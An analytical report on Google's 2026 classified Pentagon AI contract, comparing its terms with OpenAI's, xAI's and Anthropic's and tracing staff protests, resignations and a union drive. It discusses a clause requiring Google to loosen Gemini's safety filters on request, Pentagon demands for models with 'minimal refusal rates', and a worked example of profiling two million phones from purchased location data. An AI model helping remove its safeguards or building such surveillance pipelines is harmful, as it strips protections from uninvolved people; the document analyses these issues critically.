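The sentence covers only lawful decisions about operations. Google keeps any rights it has against unlawful ones, and it can presumably still decide commercial questions such as renewal. How it would pursue a complaint depends on the kind of contract. Tillipman reports that Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025 was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement outside the main rules for federal purchasing. Google's agreement from the same month was part of the same prototype programme, so it was probably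 one too. The law that normally governs contract disputes does not apply to such agreements, and the parties have only the remedies they negotiated.

Google would not necessarily be better off under an ordinary federal contract. Tillipman explains that a contractor must usually keep working during a dispute and the remedy is usually money. Neither arrangement gives Google a quick way to stop a use it objects to.

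The clause on safety settings and filters, by contrast, places a duty on Google, which agreed to help adjust them when the government asks, according to The Information. Some requests, such as a bomb-disposal unit's, would be uncontroversial. But Bullock told Nolan that if a technical safeguard keeps the government from doing something lawful, Google must remove it. If he is right, the Pentagon could hold Google in breach for refusing, although Google would have no such claim if the Pentagon ignored the advice on surveillance.

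The reports do not say whether this duty also requires Google to retrain Gemini to refuse less often. Google's statement that it supplies its "commercial models" suggests that it has not promised to do so. If it has not, Gemini may still refuse some officers' requests because of its training, even when no filter blocks them.

Google also has a newer reason to cooperate. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and limits any waiver to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also covers attempts to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system. A supplier that kept refusing to relax its filters might therefore lose its contract, regardless of the contract's terms.

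### An example: two million phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys three months of location records for two million phones in an American city. Each record contains the phone's ID number, a position and a time, but no name. The office asks Gemini to write a program that finds where each phone is overnight, matches those locations with a purchased list of home addresses, and ranks the owners by how often they were near a foreign consulate. The stated aim is to find people who may be working for a foreign intelligence service.

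The office's lawyers would first consider whether the project was lawful. They might well approve it, since the office bought the data and looking for foreign agents is a normal intelligence task. But the office would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly, if, for example, it ranked people by their attendance at political protests in order to punish them.

Google's staff would probably call the consulate project domestic mass surveillance, because almost none of the two million people are under suspicion. The Pentagon could answer that having an analyst check the ranking before anyone acts on it is appropriate human oversight. Even if that answer were wrong, the contract would not forbid the project, because its "should not" creates no duty.

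Even if Google found out about the project, it would have no right to veto it. If a filter blocked requests to identify phone owners, the office could ask Google to relax it, and Google would have to help. The Pentagon could therefore carry out the project without breaching the contract, as long as its lawyers were right about the law.

### The other companies' terms

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) in February and revised them on 2 March. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", much as Google's does. The revised text adds that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says intelligence agencies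 such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

These terms would make the consulate project much harder to justify, because they deal directly with purchased data. The office would have to argue that it was looking for foreign agents and that the records of Americans were incidental. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" leaves room for that argument. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card".

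Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told the same outlet that he did not believe the contract excluded intelligence agencies, since that would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. When OpenAI announced the revision, the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

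OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than its clause on surveillance. OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may rule out little. But the clause cites the directive by its 2023 date, and OpenAI says this holds the Pentagon to the current standard even if the policy changes later.

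OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs its models only in the cloud and does not install them on equipment in the field, such as drones. It also runs a "safety stack" around the models, layers of software that include classifiers trained to recognise prohibited requests. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over this software and that employees with security clearance take part in the work. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it can block a use before it happens. Google reportedly gave up the same kind of control when it agreed to adjust its filters on request.

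Even so, OpenAI's control depends on the Pentagon continuing to tolerate it. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful, and the answer isn't in the published text. Altman told his staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

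That was a rival's guess. xAI has not published its classified terms, and reports establish only that it accepted all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted outright prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses. Its limit on surveillance would have ruled out the consulate project, though the company had no technical way to detect it.

| Term | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, as revised in March 2026 | xAI | What Anthropic sought |
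|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" | All lawful uses | Lawful uses, with two exceptions |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance "should not" take place; possibly acceptable with human oversight | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unknown | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Not where law or policy requires human control | Unknown | No lethal autonomous warfare |
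| Safety controls | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Unknown | Reportedly, a right to enforce the two limits |
| Source of the wording | Leaked passages | Clauses chosen by OpenAI | Press reports | Court findings and press reports |

Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

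Bullock cautioned that his comparison relied on only the published part of OpenAI's contract, and that other parts might undermine the assurances. He had earlier told The Atlantic that the public had to decide whether to trust OpenAI. A company also has good reason to publish its most reassuring clauses, whereas Google did not choose which of its clauses leaked. The ranking is probably right on surveillance and on control of the filters, where the two texts clearly differ. On weapons the difference is smaller, and OpenAI's advantage comes mostly from where it runs its models.

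### The documents released in September

In September The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, cover the July 2025 agreements and some later changes, but not Google's classified amendment, which the Pentagon had not yet handed over.

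The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that, before April, Google had agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, lead seminars on responsible AI and advise on the department's AI strategy. All four companies were to join simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of their own future models. The contracts also anticipated "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is a closer relationship than "API access" suggests, although the documents do not show how much of the work Google has done.

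OpenAI's classified agreement of 27 February provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combat commands. It has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google or xAI. Its absence is only weak evidence that Google has no oversight terms, because the document most likely to contain them is still missing.

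The most disputed passage concerns refusals. One version of OpenAI's contract required the company to test and refine "mission models", meaning national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted that version.

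OpenAI denies it. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase at the company's request. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and days later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft.

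The documents leave little doubt that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but they do not show whether OpenAI ever promised one. They also make the reported clause on filters in Google's contract more believable, because officials had evidently asked OpenAI for something similar. Training a model to refuse less would go further than adjusting its filters, and no public evidence shows that Google agreed to supply such a model.

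### Whether contracts should decide such questions

Tillipman argued in March, before Google signed, that the government should not set its policy on military AI through purchasing contracts. Unlike a law, which applies to everyone and follows a public debate in Congress, a contract binds only the parties, who can rewrite it in private. Altman announced the changes to OpenAI's contract on surveillance in a social media post. The rules for using AI on Americans' data may therefore depend on which company's model an officer uses.

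She also doubts that a developer could enforce good terms. It may have no direct contract with the model's users, because another company has built the model into its own product. Cancelling would withdraw the technology completely, and only after the harmful use had taken place. The government's reported readiness to keep Claude suggests that even cancellation may not work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that private companies should not be making decisions in warfare that are properly the state's responsibility, whether about targets or about the limits on a military's use of AI. Her objection applies whether a company imposes strict limits or none.

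Both criticisms are persuasive arguments for legislation, but they are less helpful to a company that must decide what to sign before Congress acts. The law leaves purchased data and autonomous weapons largely to the Pentagon's discretion, so a supplier that accepts every lawful use accepts that discretion too. Tillipman notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed similar language for civilian contracts. Its draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or conduct analyses because of a supplier's policies.

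### The announcement of 1 May

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced its agreements for AI on classified networks. Its morning press release named seven companies, and officials added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Of the eight, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had become part of SpaceX earlier in the year, develop leading models. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, NVIDIA designs AI chips, and Reflection is a young company backed by NVIDIA.

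The War Department said all the agreements were for "lawful operational use" and did not publish their terms. Nolan reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon accepted conditions similar to those of OpenAI and xAI. It is unknown whether the three companies also promised to adjust safety filters, though this matters less for a company that supplies chips or servers than for one that trains models.

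The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. If Google refused to relax a filter, officials could take the task to another company on the list.

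## The case Google and the Pentagon made, and the replies

Google answered its staff on Tuesday 28 April, the day after it signed the contract. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, sent employees a memo saying that "we have proudly worked with defense departments" since the company's founding. Miller (2026) notes in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Walker did not directly confirm the contract existed. Walker's main reason was that "staying engaged with governments" on matters including national security would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). Neither remark addresses the signatories' point that Google could not see what happened on a secret network.

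Google has said little else in public to defend the deal. The other arguments for signing come from earlier remarks by its executives, from the Pentagon, and from outsiders who object to companies setting rules for armies.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier should not have the authority to forbid what the law allows. Americans elect a president and a Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can hear complaints that officials have broken them. Voters don't elect the head of a technology company, so if a supplier can forbid a lawful use, its managers can overrule officials whom voters can remove. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the Pentagon compares such a supplier to an aircraft maker that tells the military which missions it may fly.

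The argument is also practical, because even a sensible restriction may fail in a case its author did not foresee, and soldiers would be the ones harmed. Suppose the crew of an air-defence battery asks a model to rank incoming drones by how dangerous they are, and a filter meant to block requests about weapons stops the answer. The crew has seconds to act and can't ring the supplier to explain.

Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this view. Small Wars Journal objected that, when contracts set the rules, one company can end up setting them for some of the most consequential technology in history because of "its founder's conscience". Khlaaf similarly objects to companies making decisions in warfare.

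The best reply is that the law has very few rules in this field. Platformer points out that no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI, so permission for "all lawful use" allows almost anything. A use may be lawful because Congress approved it or because Congress has never dealt with it. Analyzing purchased location records is closer to the second case. The April signatories worried about uses like this, which a government lawyer could approve but which might still do great harm.

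The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that flexible policies on the use of AI wear down human judgement in ways that are hard to see and harder to reverse, without anyone crossing an obvious legal line. For example, an officer who approves a program's suggested targets every day may gradually spend less time on each one and might be checking very little after a year, even though no single approval would be illegal.

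The Pentagon's appeal to democracy is also incomplete. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) shares Tillipman's objection to settling such questions in contract talks. That objection applies to the Pentagon's preferred terms as much as to Anthropic's, since Congress never voted on "any lawful use".

The aircraft comparison is a stronger argument against Anthropic than against the April letter. A manufacturer that sells a bomber and then wants to choose its missions is claiming some authority over the air force. The signatories instead asked Google not to sell, which is a decision only about the company's own work and would have left the Pentagon free to use another company's model however it liked.

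Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI, says people who want to defend the Pentagon find it much easier to defend the principle that governments should have some influence over AI than to defend what this government did. He compares the problem to planning rules. Someone may believe that cities should control what people build, but also that the current mayor is wrong to block all new housing, and so has to choose between the procedure and the result.

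Part of this dispute is the factual question of how far existing law restrains the military, and the sceptics have the better evidence on purchased data. The rest is about values, because people who agree that the law is inadequate may still disagree about whether a company should defer to an elected government until Congress improves it.

### The best AI for democracies

Walker's argument about democracies had been DeepMind's policy for some time. Hassabis told a staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach, according to Claw Times, which relays a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, said at the same meeting that Google had a "robust process" for judging such work.

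Private companies build the leading American models, so a strong version of the argument is that if they hold back while China's armed forces use the best models they can get, the armies of democracies will fight with worse tools. Civilians may suffer as well as soldiers, because a weaker model is more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Small Wars Journal called Anthropic's position incoherent and the Pentagon's system a "regulatory vacuum", and it also considered it dangerous for a company to withdraw on its own.

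Hassabis also had a commercial reason. In his 2025 interview with Perrigo, he said that working with governments helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. Google therefore had grounds to sign even if the argument about democracy was weak, though this does not count against that argument.

Turner is willing to accept the whole premise, including that the United States would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, but he denies that Google must therefore give the Pentagon everything it demands. The company could agree to the uses that help against a rival and decline the others, which was the purpose of his 25-page proposal. If Google had no choice about signing, he adds, it could still have used its considerable influence to lobby Congress for legal safeguards.

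This reply is most convincing on the surveillance clause. It is hard to see how the power to profile millions of Americans who are under no suspicion would help the United States keep up with China's army. That power might also damage what Walker and Hassabis want to protect, since freedom from that kind of scrutiny is one difference between a democracy and its rivals.

The reply is weaker for other uses, because the Pentagon was not offering to let Google allow some uses and refuse others. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google probably had to allow every lawful use on classified networks or none. The downside of allowing none depends on how much worse off American forces would have been without Gemini, and neither side has published an estimate of that.

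### A general-purpose tool

Google can also argue that it is supplying the same kind of commercial models it sells to banks and hospitals, rather than building a weapon. An officer might use Gemini to write a supply schedule or compare two lists of targets, but Google designed it for neither task. People do not usually blame the maker of a spreadsheet for what an army calculates with it. Hassabis made a similar distinction in 2025 between commodity models and custom work.

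A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The researcher saw "huge risks" in offering Google's models for tasks such as surveillance and weapons because Google had not trained or evaluated them specifically for those uses. A company that makes a targeting system tests it on targets, learns how often it is wrong and tells the buyer. An officer cannot learn from Gemini's general tests how often it would be wrong when picking out rocket launchers in a particular desert. If nobody else runs that test, being general-purpose makes Gemini less safe for targeting.

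Google also reportedly agreed to adjust the filters on request, which goes beyond supplying a standard product. The more it adapts Gemini for the Pentagon, the less it resembles the maker of a spreadsheet. Google has not said how much it has adapted Gemini.

Turner himself argues that Google cannot escape responsibility by saying it does not know how the Pentagon uses its product, because it knows the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons and has signed away its ability to object. According to him, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request had more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. He grants that the contract does not commit Google to arming anything, and that a signatory of the 2018 weapons pledge might therefore say that nobody at Google is supporting autonomous weapons.

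Ordinary morality partly supports both sides. A shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling a kitchen knife to a stranger, but does wrong by selling it to a man shouting threats in the street. The Pentagon falls between these two customers. It is a lawful buyer with many harmless uses for Gemini, but it is also openly interested in one use that the pledge's signatories promised not to support. The word "support" is vague, so honest people could read the pledge either way, though Turner's reading fits the signatories' promise to stay out of every stage from development to use.

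### Whether a refusal would have changed anything

OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" before Google did. Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud firms, in a statement quoted by eWeek. If Google had refused, officers could have used another company's model for classified work. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on any one of them.

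Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* goes further and argues that even if every large technology company refused, the Pentagon could still use open-weight models, which their makers publish for anyone to run. It has already deployed dozens of them. On this view, Anthropic's stand was mainly posturing and may have helped its reputation.

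The military's reported dependence on Claude suggests that models are less interchangeable than this. Officials would hardly have considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude if an open-weight model could have immediately replaced it. If Google had refused, the military would probably have faced some delay and inconvenience, but the refusal would not have stopped any use for long.

It might have mattered more for the terms. The researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that each company that hands over a general-purpose model with few limits makes such contracts look normal, and that they will be harder to tighten when the models are more capable. Turner hoped for a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic for similar reasons, though he expects xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway.

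No one can now test whether such a front was possible, but the timing gives the idea some support. At the end of February, Google had not signed for classified work and OpenAI was about to revise its terms under pressure. By May, the Pentagon had eight companies on its list. Google was among the earlier companies to sign, when the argument that everyone else had signed was much weaker than it would be for the last company.

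This argument is also hard to reconcile with Walker's. If democracies need Gemini because it is so good, withholding it would have made a difference. Google did little for democracy by supplying Gemini if the Pentagon could easily have replaced it. A defender can resolve the conflict by saying that one more supplier makes the arrangement more reliable and keeps prices down. That is a sensible reason to sign, but a modest one compared with the harms the staff feared.

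### The threat of Anthropic's treatment

Nolan says Google could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's language could have brought serious legal and business risks. Google has not said publicly that it signed for this reason.

The risk was real in April, when one of the two supply chain risk labels on Anthropic was in force and nobody knew how the courts would finally rule. Google had more government business to lose than Anthropic did, and also had its antitrust cases to worry about. Its directors owe duties to shareholders, and a label that frightened away defence contractors would have hurt people at Google Cloud who had no part in the dispute.

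Google was also better able than almost any other company to withstand retaliation from the Pentagon. Most of its income comes from advertising, and it already ran parts of the Pentagon's cloud at secret and top secret level, so the government would have hurt itself by cutting the company off. Officers were already using Anthropic's model on classified networks when that company's dispute began, whereas Google could have let its talks fail quietly over the wording. Whether the Pentagon would have punished Google for that is unknown, because no other large supplier tried it.

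Turner thinks a second refusal, from a company of Google's size, would have changed how the whole industry behaved, but this is a guess about how officials and rivals would have reacted. His earlier warning to Google's lawyers, that the threat would return if it succeeded once, is a safer claim, because people usually repeat threats that succeed.

Fear of punishment is a different kind of reason from the others, because it may excuse a decision but does not show that the decision was good. It also weakens the argument about elected government, since a company that signed because it feared unlawful retaliation had little reason to trust the same officials to decide what "lawful" meant. Judge Lin later found that the administration had broken the law in its treatment of Anthropic, although the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label.

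### A seat at the table

Hassabis has explained why he prefers influence from inside to formal safeguards. He told his biographer that when he sold DeepMind, he at first wanted to secure safety in a "trustless" way, one that didn't depend on anyone's good intentions. He later worked instead on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he could take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. Turner quotes these remarks to dispute them.

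This approach has much in its favour. An executive who stays can affect many decisions, most of them out of public sight, instead of protesting once by resigning. According to the letter's organisers, Google proposed limits on surveillance and weapons during the negotiations, so somebody inside the company must have wanted them. Google also withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. A board of outsiders might do no better. Turner reports Hassabis's view that such a board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

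Turner questions what Hassabis's senior position has achieved. Hassabis held it throughout, yet the classified deal contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns. Turner writes that if insiders could not win one enforceable clause on the clearest test Gemini was ever likely to face, it is hard to say when they would. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst that he, Turner, had thought possible. He answers the argument that boards fail in a crisis by saying that an executive faces the same crisis with less openness and stronger reasons to give way, including company shares and friendships with colleagues.

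Andreas Kirsch, who was also a research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached a similar conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*. He describes Hassabis's choice as a bet on trust instead of governance, and treats the Pentagon contract as the test of that bet. He compares the bet with the laboratory's record, including the ethics board that lapsed after one meeting and the exclusions that Google dropped in 2025.

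The record supports Kirsch's complaint about trust, but it also raises a problem for his alternative. The ethics board and the 2018 Principles were themselves forms of governance, and they failed because Google's leaders could ignore or rewrite them. A structure helps only if somebody outside the leadership can enforce it. Turner seems to accept this when he calls for binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. His own framework would not have fully met that standard, because it let the chief executive overrule the review body.

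The people involved have not said how much Hassabis influenced the contract, though they could. Outsiders can judge only the result, which is bad for his side of the argument. Someone could still believe he was right to stay because of what he may prevent later.

Turner does not think this belief is enough for someone who signed the 2018 pledge. He thinks a pledge binds even when keeping it requires sacrifice, and that breaking one makes every later promise less credible. He sees three honest options for a signatory at Google: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or leave. Dean left in August, and Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge but noted that no public information connects it with the contract.

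### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis made his best-known defence of Google's position a year before the contract. About a week after the company rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025, he said "Our values and our intent has not changed", as quoted in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). That April he told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He was defending the new principles, not the terms the Pentagon later proposed, but the test he described is the one Google says it applies to military work.

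He reasoned that the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms and to go ahead only when the benefits were substantially greater, which he called a high bar. He added that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. Lue gave the staff the same test in January 2026, saying the "north star for the analysis" was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

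This description of the 2018 text is half right, because it omits the weapons that Google had promised not to build regardless of the benefits. Turner says that Hassabis announced the removal of these prohibitions, so he cannot be right that nothing changed. Turner is correct if "principles" means the published rules. If Hassabis meant the values behind them, his claim could be true, but nobody outside Google could check it.

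An earlier promise makes the claim even harder to accept. According to Turner, Hassabis himself has said that under the 2014 sale "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", an absolute condition that left no room for weighing competing considerations.

Turner's deeper objection is that a balancing test is not a principle. He argues that people adopt principles in advance so they cannot talk themselves out of them later, when the benefits of an exception look large. A promise to decide each case on its merits does not bind anyone. The wording loosens the test further. Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* highlights the word "likely" in the 2025 version, which requires the "likely overall benefits" to outweigh the risks Google can foresee. A company that expects large benefits and has not looked hard for risks could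 easily pass this test.

Case-by-case judgement has advantages. Rules written in 2018, when Google sold nothing like Gemini, were bound to fit some later cases badly. A strict ban on weapons might stop the company from helping to shoot down missiles aimed at a city, and Turner's own framework made an exception for that kind of defence. Someone who trusts the judgement of Google's leaders will want them to be free to decide each case.

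The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to trust people under pressure. Fixed rules are most useful when the people applying them have strong reasons to reach a particular answer. In April 2026 Google had a large customer and several competitors, and it had recently seen what could happen to a company that refused. People at Google may have weighed all this fairly in Lue's "robust process", but the company has not said whether the process covered the classified contract, who took part, or what harms they weighed against the benefits.

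## May to December 2026: what the staff, Google and Congress did next

### The first week after the signing

Researchers at Google DeepMind began publicly criticising the contract the day after Google signed it. Andreas Kirsch, then a senior research scientist there, wrote on 28 April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to work that day. He also thought the deal violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes him calling the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Turner, who had not yet resigned, posted that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported that week.

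Staff kept signing the April letter after it had failed to stop the deal, and it had around 1,000 signatures by 4 May. Nolan's August article says more than 580 staff signed, and that they did so after the deal to ask Pichai to reconsider it. Bloomberg had already reported that figure before Google signed the deal, so it is an early count and not a sign that people withdrew their names.

Many employees did not react because they did not know about the contract. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in early May that Google had never clearly told its staff that it had signed. The researcher said that people at the laboratory had previously taken pride in "doing AI for good", but that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people without enough oversight. Google's closest response to such concerns had been an internal memo about "responsible AI", possibly the one Walker sent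 on 28 April.

### A union bid in London

On 5 May DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions as representatives of an agreed group of staff. The request covered about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan calls the request the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory. She traces the campaign to February 2025, when Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance, and says the Pentagon deal finally prompted staff to act.

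The CWU said the workers wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military" (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). This demand went much further than the April letter, since it would have taken Gemini off GenAI.mil as well as classified networks. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists more limited demands: that Google restore its ban on developing AI weapons and mass surveillance tools, set up independent ethics oversight and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could meet all of these and still sell the Pentagon a model for translating documents.

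Google and the unions disagreed about how much support the unions had. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reported that DeepMind staff in the CWU had voted 98% in favour, while a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements could be true, because the union had asked its own members and Google was talking about the whole workforce. The members' vote is weak evidence of what staff outside the union wanted.

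Google turned the request down on 20 May. Its spokesperson said it had declined voluntary recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). British law can force an employer to bargain only on those three subjects, and the workers' campaign was about none of them. This wording anticipated an argument Google made openly later in the year.

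The company offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened a window of 20 working days, which the parties could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose recognition. In August, Nolan reported that the two sides had clashed over which employees belonged in the bargaining unit. Google said it was negotiating in good faith and that the process was at an early stage.

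### Mayrhofer and Turner resign

René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on security, resigned in June. He said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" and that leaving had become "unavoidable" (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). The Pentagon contract was his main reason. He also accused management of quietly abandoning its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy (eWeek, *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026).

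Mayrhofer objected both to the decisions and to how Google made them. He wrote that nobody debated or communicated them within the company: "It is just decided by top-level management." Because he was a director, his complaint suggests that Google had not consulted or informed even some staff well above the researchers. He stayed at Google until 31 August to serve out his notice.

Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, left on 9 June, six weeks after the signing, and published his account on 15 July. "Once Google signed the Pentagon deal, I just couldn't do any more work," he wrote. In a shorter statement, he said he had resigned because DeepMind "broke its founding promise", meaning the condition on military use that its founders had obtained in 2014.

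On his last day, Turner used an internal discussion channel to challenge Hassabis's claim that Google's principles had not changed. He says many colleagues expressed disappointment.

Turner's published account is mostly about people he thinks should have helped him. He holds Hegseth and President Trump partly responsible for the outcome, but says he was most disappointed by AI specialists who had spoken publicly about ethics and then did little. Besides Dean, Hassabis and Russell, he names Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. Bengio's office told him in February that Bengio would not make a statement, and gave no reason. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration explains part of this reluctance.

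These specialists may have been saving their influence for a more important dispute. Turner replies that this cannot explain why they also ignored small requests, such as introducing him to decision-makers at Google. His reply is somewhat persuasive, but he can only infer their motives, and some of them may have acted privately. When he wrote, he had not joined another AI company and said he was unemployed, so he was not promoting a competitor.

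### What Congress was considering

Turner concluded that society could not depend on ethical individuals to stand firm and would eventually need legislation. When Google signed the contract, Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios. Campaigners hoped to add such limits to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Committees in both chambers planned to work through the bill over the summer.

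The Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2018 weapons pledge, wanted AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon to be more transparent and the government to modernise how it tests AI systems before using them. Its representative, Hamza Chaudhry, told Axios that congressional offices had been in touch more often in recent weeks.

Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argued that a person with no time to consider a decision will approve the machine's suggestion, whatever it is. The group also wanted Congress to have AI systems thoroughly checked before the Pentagon awarded contracts for them.

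A minimum time would be easier to enforce than the "appropriate" human judgement that the Pentagon's directive requires, because an inspector could check it against the system's log. But at the five-second minimum, an officer could approve 100 targets in little more than eight minutes. The rule would prevent the fastest kinds of automation without ensuring that anyone had examined the evidence for a target. It would not restrict surveillance with purchased data.

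A new law could change what Google's contract allows without either party renegotiating it. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", so it would no longer cover anything Congress prohibited. If Congress required a warrant to analyse purchased location records, for example, the Pentagon could no longer use Gemini to search them without one. The Pentagon could not avoid the law by switching to OpenAI or xAI, because it would apply to them too. Google would still be unable to see whether officers on an air-gapped network obeyed the law.

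Members of Congress also had to legislate without having seen the full contracts, as Senator Warren complained in July.

### August: Hassabis steps back and Dean leaves

On 5 August Hassabis told staff that he was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, according to Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai presented the changes as a way to speed up Google's AI work while giving more attention to science and the future of AGI.

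Employees gave Nolan a less flattering explanation. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next large model, had missed three release dates, and three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize writing code. In one week in June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. The engineers saw the reshuffle as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. He reports to Pichai but does not have the title of chief executive. Google denied that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

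Both explanations concern the development of AI models, not the Pentagon. Nolan includes the dispute over defence work among DeepMind's troubles that year, but none of her sources says Hassabis lost his post because of it. No public evidence connects his move with the contract.

News of Dean's departure came minutes after the announcement about Hassabis. He reportedly left for his new company, Discovery Loop. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and the brief supporting Anthropic, so the contract may well have troubled him, but no public evidence shows that he left because of it. Turner says Pichai tried to keep him. Alphabet's investment in the new company suggests he left on good terms, though it doesn't show what he thought of the contract.

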